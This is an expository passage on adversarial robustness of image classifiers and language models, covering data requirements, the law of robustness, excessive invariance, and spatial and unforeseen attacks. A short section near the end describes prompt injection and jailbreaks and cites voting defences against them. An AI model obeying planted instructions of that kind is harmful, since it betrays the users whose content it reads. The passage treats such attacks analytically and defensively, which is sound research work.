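A robust classifier can be hard to learn even when one exists. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm. In its main example, each input is $x = y\theta + \text{noise}$, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$ and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of up to order $d^{1/4}$. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows roughly as $\sqrt d$. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) sketches why, using a classifier that estimates $\theta$ by averaging the vectors $y_i x_i$.

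Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The classifier uses its estimate of $\theta$ as its weights. With one training example, this estimate is very noisy, but most of the errors cancel when the classifier adds up the features. On a new input, the correct class leads by 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so clean accuracy is 99.99%. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.5 reduces the lead by half the sum of the absolute weights. The errors do not cancel in that sum, so the attack removes about 20,000 and nearly always succeeds. With 25 examples, the weights are less noisy and the attack removes only about 5,800. The remaining lead is almost six standard deviations, so the attack almost never succeeds.

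*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that the extra examples can be unlabelled for this problem. According to *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, the need for extra examples disappears for nonlinear classifiers when the features take only two values. In that case, rounding each feature to the nearer value removes any small perturbation.

Prach and Lampert constructed a much worse case. Each input has many features that are $+1$ or $-1$, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination. One more feature contains the label directly but is small enough for an attack to erase. An ordinary classifier can use that feature, but a robust classifier has to learn the label of each combination separately. With 50,000 training examples, 23 features are enough to keep average robust accuracy below 51%, because there are over four million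 combinations. Real labels follow far more regular rules.

Still, CIFAR-10 resembles this problem in that much of the information that makes ordinary networks accurate is in directions where small perturbations can erase it. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered from most to least variance. The components after the first 512 account for only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone reached about 85% test accuracy. Training on the first 16, which account for 72% of the variance, gave only 43%. When they combined the first 16 with those after the first 512, clean accuracy was 86%, but the certified accuracy of a 1-Lipschitz network was only 35%.

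Results on training images also point to a shortage of data. Yang and colleagues measured these accuracies on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD.

| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | PGD, training images | PGD, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.81% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 94.90% | 80.74% | 25.26% | 21.32% |
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
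| TRADES, strongest | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |
| TRADES with dropout | 96.60% | 84.69% | 78.81% | 52.32% |

Adversarial training made the network robust on nearly all the training images but fewer than half of the test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed this gap for TRADES and slightly improved both clean and robust test accuracy. The network trained with the gradient penalty was not robust even on most of the training images, so more data alone would probably not have fixed the problem.

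### The law of robustness

The number of parameters in a network may also limit how smooth it can be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes about $d$ times as many parameters as merely fitting them. For $n$ training examples with noisy labels and a network with $p$ parameters, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

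$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

if the network fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow.

A rough count of functions explains the formula. In high dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data. If the inputs typically have length about 1, the chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant $L$ departs far enough from its average to match one noisy label is about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that it matches $n$ such labels is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit all $n$ labels only if $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$.

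For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. Only the order of magnitude matters here, because the formula leaves out constants and treats the images as varying freely in all 3,072 dimensions. The theorem also assumes a form of isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for general data, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough.

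The law gives a minimum size, but it does not guarantee that a larger network will be smooth or that smoothness on the training data will carry over to new images. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection to robust generalisation as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied it for squared error. If the clean training loss is $\hat R_0$, the training loss under attacks of size $\rho$ is at most

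$$\big(\sqrt{\hat R_0} + L\rho\big)^2$$

The average loss on new data is at least the variance of the label noise. Suppose that variance is 0.25, the clean training loss is 0.01 and $L\rho = 0.1$. The training loss under attack is then at most 0.04, so the average loss on new data is at least 0.21 higher. Smoothness cannot remove this gap, because the network has memorised label noise.

More and colleagues then derived lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Over all functions with a given Lipschitz limit, the bound is of order $n^{1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the input dimension, the same as without attacks. For functions with low loss, the bound also depends on the size of the attack. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, so the first bound hardly grows with the amount of data. The second is informative only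 if an unspecified constant is below about one half. The results link the two problems in theory, but they do not predict how robust a real image classifier will be.

### More data and larger networks

When Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with total computation held constant, each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points. Extra computation alone helped much less. The networks could also fit the full training set robustly, so their size was not the main limit at that amount of data. Certified accuracy continued to improve with the addition of images generated by a diffusion model.

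At that rate, going from 61.7% to 90% certified accuracy would take nearly six doublings, or about 2.5 million images. This estimate is optimistic because the gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, and it applies only to a radius of 0.14.

Larger and newer networks have improved both clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured publicly available models, using AutoAttack at 4/255 for robust accuracy.

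| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Clean accuracy lost | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.35% | 63.99% | 12.4 points | 34.96% |
| Swin-B | 84.84% | 76.86% | 8.0 points | 56.16% |
| Swin-L | 86.13% | 78.53% | 7.6 points | 59.56% |

The adversarially trained Swin-L is more accurate on clean images than the normally trained ResNet-50. The drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training was more than a third smaller for the Swin-B than for the ResNet-50, although their training recipes also differed. Moving from the Swin-B to the larger Swin-L reduced the drop by less than half a percentage point.

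Prach and Lampert cite the 2024 scaling study by Bartoldson and coworkers, which concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with the methods of the time would take far more computation than training that period's large language models.

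## Evidence on errors that local smoothness does not prevent

A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is perfectly smooth, since its input gradient is zero everywhere. No perturbation can change its output, so its accuracy is 10% both on the original test images and under AutoAttack, which typically reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

A certificate has the same limitation, because it proves only that an answer is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require the true label at the moment of prediction, and no current method comes close. Robust accuracy partly solves this by using labelled test images, but it covers only small neighbourhoods of those images and assumes that the true label is constant within each one.

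### Confident answers on noise

Far from any photograph, even very robust networks give confident answers to meaningless images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from images of pure random noise and changed them by gradient ascent until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They then measured how widely the resulting images spread, using the participation ratio

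$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along their $j$-th principal component. The ratio is 1 if the images vary along a single direction and 3,072 if they vary equally along every direction in the space of CIFAR-10 images.

The ratio was about 10 for real photographs of one class, about 3,060 for an ordinary network, and still about 250 for the most robust of the 18 networks tested. Most of the generated images still looked like noise, except for a few classes in the most robust networks. For example, a network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses.

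Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until these ratios fall to the level of natural images. Their method probably exaggerates the link between the ratios and robustness. The starting images already vary equally in all 3,072 directions, and an ordinary network needs only a tiny change to them to reach 90%, so its final images keep nearly all of that variation. A high ratio is then largely another sign that small changes to an image alter the network's output. But the noise images are real errors, and flattening the loss around photographs did not remove them.

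### Excessive invariance

A network can also be too smooth, giving the same answer when the true label changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed this on ImageNet with an invertible network, which loses no information about the image. The network outputs 1,000 class scores and a much longer list of numbers that play no part in the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. A gradient-based search produced nearly the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152.

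These networks had not been trained for robustness. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the evidence in the image.

These changes were unlimited in size. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that the problem also occurs within the usual perturbation budgets, where robust networks are more vulnerable to it than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define an invariance-based adversarial example as an image $x^*$ near a correctly classified image $x$ such that

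$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne O(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \epsilon$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $O$ gives the true label, in practice the one people choose. The altered image must still belong to some recognisable class.

To make such images from MNIST digits, they searched for the most similar training image of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the original towards that image within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

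The table shows how often the automatic alterations succeeded and, when they did, how often each of two networks gave the new label. The robust network was adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, so only the 0.3 row tests it within that budget.

| Alteration | New label for people | Ordinary network agrees | Robust network agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25 pixels, any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% |
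| Every pixel, up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel, up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

At 0.3, only 21 alterations succeeded, so the comparison is between seven images and none. The trend across training budgets is more convincing. As Tramèr and colleagues raised the budget from 0 to 0.4, the networks agreed with people less and less often, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network.

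They also tested a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits but agreed with people on only 63%. People gave a different label to 88% of the digits altered by hand at 0.4, and the network agreed with people on only 12% of all the hand-altered digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the alteration has turned the digit into a different one.

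Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because MNIST contains few images that lie between two digits. Some features also predict the label in this dataset without defining it. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good predictor of an 8 and remains one under perturbations of 0.4, but a person would not use it to identify an 8.

People saw a different digit in 21% of the MNIST images altered by 0.3. This also weakens an argument from the previous section, which relied on Yang and colleagues' finding that the closest training images with different labels were 0.737 apart. That distance seems large enough for a classifier to tolerate changes of 0.3.

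### Why one radius cannot suit every image

Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives image $x$ a different true label. If the training budget is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, a network that meets the training objective must mislabel some image of another class. If the budget is smaller, some changes that preserve the true label may exceed the budget and still cause the network to make an error. Suppose $\epsilon^*(x)$ is 0.3 for one digit and 0.6 for another. A budget of 0.4 is then too large for the first and may be too small for the second.

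Choosing a separate budget for each image would not solve the problem either, because the usual norms do not measure how much a change alters what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an $\ell_2$ length of 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A network whose output stays the same under every change of that length would miss the pineapple, but without that constraint it may respond to the noise.

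A better distance measure would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a measure, one could classify any image correctly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that constructing the measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

How much this matters in practice depends on the perturbation budget. The pineapple perturbation has a length of 19, more than six times the usual $\ell_2$ budget on ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10, even the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 seems too large for some images.

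Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. On 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

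If people would have labelled all the other test images correctly, their accuracy under these attacks would be 90.46%. That is close to the maximum of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict for adversarial training with unlimited data and computation. The two figures may agree partly by chance, since there were only three labellers, all from the research team. Still, invalid images account for only slightly more than a quarter of the network's errors. Excluding them raises its accuracy only to 79.49% and leaves 1,902 errors.

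There is also evidence that robust training reduces some kinds of invariance. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for images that a network represents very differently internally but that activate the same output. For networks robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, these images were on average easier to interpret than those for an ordinary ResNet-50. Tramèr and colleagues cite a similar finding that images of different classes with nearly the same scores are hard to find in a robust network.

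The results are compatible. A robust network may keep more information about what an image shows, so that its scores change when the object changes completely. But its final label can still stay the same when a change no larger than those it was trained to resist turns one digit into another.

### Smoothness away from the training images

Smoothness learned at training images may not extend to new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found larger gradients on test images than on training images, with a gap proportional to the square root of the number of input values. They suggested that networks return to their initial steepness away from the training images. This is consistent with the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm before training, which is proportional to the same square root, but they did not test the explanation directly.

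They see two possible remedies. One is more data, as Schmidt and colleagues had proposed. The other is to design networks that limit how large their gradients can be, such as Lipschitz-bounded networks.

Robustness does carry over to new images to some extent, or robust test accuracy would be zero. It can also carry over to new kinds of image. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained robust networks on several domains and tested them on a domain not used in training. Both robustness under attack and certified robustness carried over, and the amount was only weakly related to how similar the domains looked. The same was true in a medical application, where adversarial training greatly improved robustness in the new setting with little loss of clean accuracy.

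### Large changes that leave the label alone

Many harmless changes to an image are very large in every usual norm. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some values by the full brightness range, about 32 times the $\ell_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10. A sticker that covers 5 by 5 pixels in a colour image and changes each of the 75 values by 0.5 has an $\ell_2$ length of 4.3, compared with the usual budget of 0.5. A guarantee within these budgets, even a perfect one, doesn't cover either change.

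Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height. They tried 775 combinations for each image and counted the network as wrong on that image if it misclassified any of them.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 26% |
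| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 31% |

Engstrom and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks as well as ordinary ones and found that robustness to pixel changes does not imply robustness to rotations and shifts. Combining pixel changes with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more than either kind of attack alone.

Gradient-based attacks did much worse than trying every combination of the angle and the two shifts. The loss has many separate peaks as a function of these three numbers, and an attack that climbs the nearest peak often misses the highest. A small gradient with respect to them would therefore be weak evidence of robustness too. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image helped, as did taking a majority vote over several transformed copies at test time. With these methods, the paper's best ImageNet network reached 56% accuracy under the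 strongest attack, compared with 34% for a network trained on randomly rotated and shifted images.

Defences can also fail against other kinds of perturbation that were not used in training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a set of such attacks for ImageNet, four of them new. The defences they tested had little robustness to these attacks, and the usual $\ell_\infty$ tests measured robustness only narrowly. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), which compared 32 attacks on 100 ImageNet classes, likewise recommends testing many types and sizes of perturbation. Adversarial training can even reduce robustness to other changes, as when it lowered accuracy on images with fog or low contrast.

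Robust training can make a network depend more on the background. Suppose one feature describes the object and always equals 0.4 for one class and −0.4 for the other. A second feature describes the background and equals 2 or −2, with a sign that matches the class in 95% of the training images. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 can erase the first feature but can't change the sign of the second. The most robust classifier therefore uses the background and is 95% accurate, with or without an attack. If it is used where backgrounds are unrelated to the class, its accuracy drops to 50%. A classifier that uses the object would be 100% accurate in both settings without an attack.

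In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) analyse this effect in linear regression. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, adversarial training increases reliance on misleading features only when those features have a larger scale than the genuine ones, as in the example. For $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, it increases that reliance regardless of scale. They also find that misleading features can improve robust accuracy while the test images share them, so a model may score better on a standard robustness test by relying on features that fail later.

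### Language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. There is no such thing as changing a token by 0.01. However, the first step inside the model replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the loss does have a gradient with respect to those numbers. If $e$ is the embedding of the current token and $e'$ that of a replacement, the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

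$$\nabla_e L \cdot (e' - e)$$

The estimate is reliable only if the two embeddings are close together, and even the nearest other token's embedding may be too far away. Most points near $e$ also don't correspond to any token, so smoothness there protects against inputs that no text can produce.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Is Not Enough*, used this gradient to study quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. With 3-bit weights, LLaMA-2-7B predicted almost as well as the original model, but its gradients at the embeddings were noticeably larger. The gradients grew sharply when the weights were stored with even fewer bits.

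Xu and colleagues then added a term to the quantisation procedure to keep the gradients close to those of the original model. With 2-bit weights, average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests rose from 46.03% to 46.67%, compared with 62.01% for the unquantised model. They therefore describe smoothness as a supplement to accurate predictions, which remain the main factor. They did not test any attacks, so the result concerns ordinary performance.

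A model can also lose smoothness without a clear change in its embedding gradient. In a model trained from the start with about 1.58 bits per weight, the embedding gradient was nearly the same as in a full-precision model, but gradients further inside the network were clearly larger. Xu and colleagues therefore penalised the gradient one layer later in these models, and average accuracy rose by 0.12 to 0.89 percentage points across three model sizes.

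The main attacks on language models are prompt injections and jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model gives an answer it was trained to refuse. These attacks are not small perturbations, and both can involve whole paragraphs of new text.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, separates attacks that make small, local changes to the input from those that do not. For local changes and a model that makes a definite decision, such as choosing the better of two answers, the thesis proves that

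$$V \le 1 - R$$

where $V$ is the model's vulnerability and $R$ is the expected probability that its decision survives a small change. If $R$ is 0.95, the vulnerability is at most 5%. For attacks that are not local, Maloyan offers only a model fitted to experimental data. The defences that helped most in the experiments were also of a different kind. When a committee of seven different models voted on the decision, the success rate of injection attacks on one small model fell from 73.8% to 19.3%.

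No single radius suits text either. Inserting the word "not" into a question can reverse the correct answer, while adding a page of planted instructions should leave the answer unchanged. A model has to respond to the small edit and ignore the large one, which is the opposite of what smoothness with respect to edit size would give.

### Is local smoothness at least necessary?

Defenders of smoothness can reply that they never meant it to be sufficient, and that nobody expects a gradient penalty to prevent errors caused by a rotated input or a planted instruction. On this view, smoothness is necessary for resisting small perturbations, and other errors require other methods.

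Even that is too strong if taken literally, because a network with large margins can have large gradients and still be robust. For two classes, let $M$ be the correct class's lead at an image. The label stays the same under every perturbation of size up to $\epsilon$ exactly when the lead stays positive throughout that distance. The lead's average rate of decline over a distance $\epsilon$ must therefore be less than $M/\epsilon$. With a lead of 10 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.5, that rate can be almost 20. Multiplying all of a robust network's scores by a large constant gives a network that has large gradients and is just as robust.

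Dividing the gradient by the margin does not rescue the claim. Suppose the lead at distance $t$ from the image, in some direction, is

$$10 + 5\sin(1000\,t)$$

The lead never falls below 5 in that direction, so there is no error at any distance. The first-order estimate wrongly puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.002 because the slope at the image is 5,000. A model can be robust even where the slope is steep, as long as the total fall in the lead is limited.

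The claim is true in a weaker form. Any robust classifier with two classes, even one with steep scores, has a smooth counterpart that makes the same decisions. The counterpart's score is the $\ell_2$ distance to the decision boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. This score never changes faster than the input, and its size at each image is the distance to the nearest change of label. Brau and colleagues describe networks, called signed distance classifiers, that are designed to approximate this function.

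The networks that researchers train rarely resemble the sine example. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, gradient size predicted vulnerability to very small perturbations well. Small gradients are therefore a useful sign of robustness when networks share a loss function and have similar margins, although robustness does not logically require them.

When a small change to an input alters its true label, a network must change its output sharply to classify both inputs correctly. If a digit becomes a different digit at a distance of 0.3, the original class's lead over the other classes must fall from $M$ to below zero over that distance. The lead must therefore fall at an average rate of more than $M/0.3$, or about 33 for a lead of 10.
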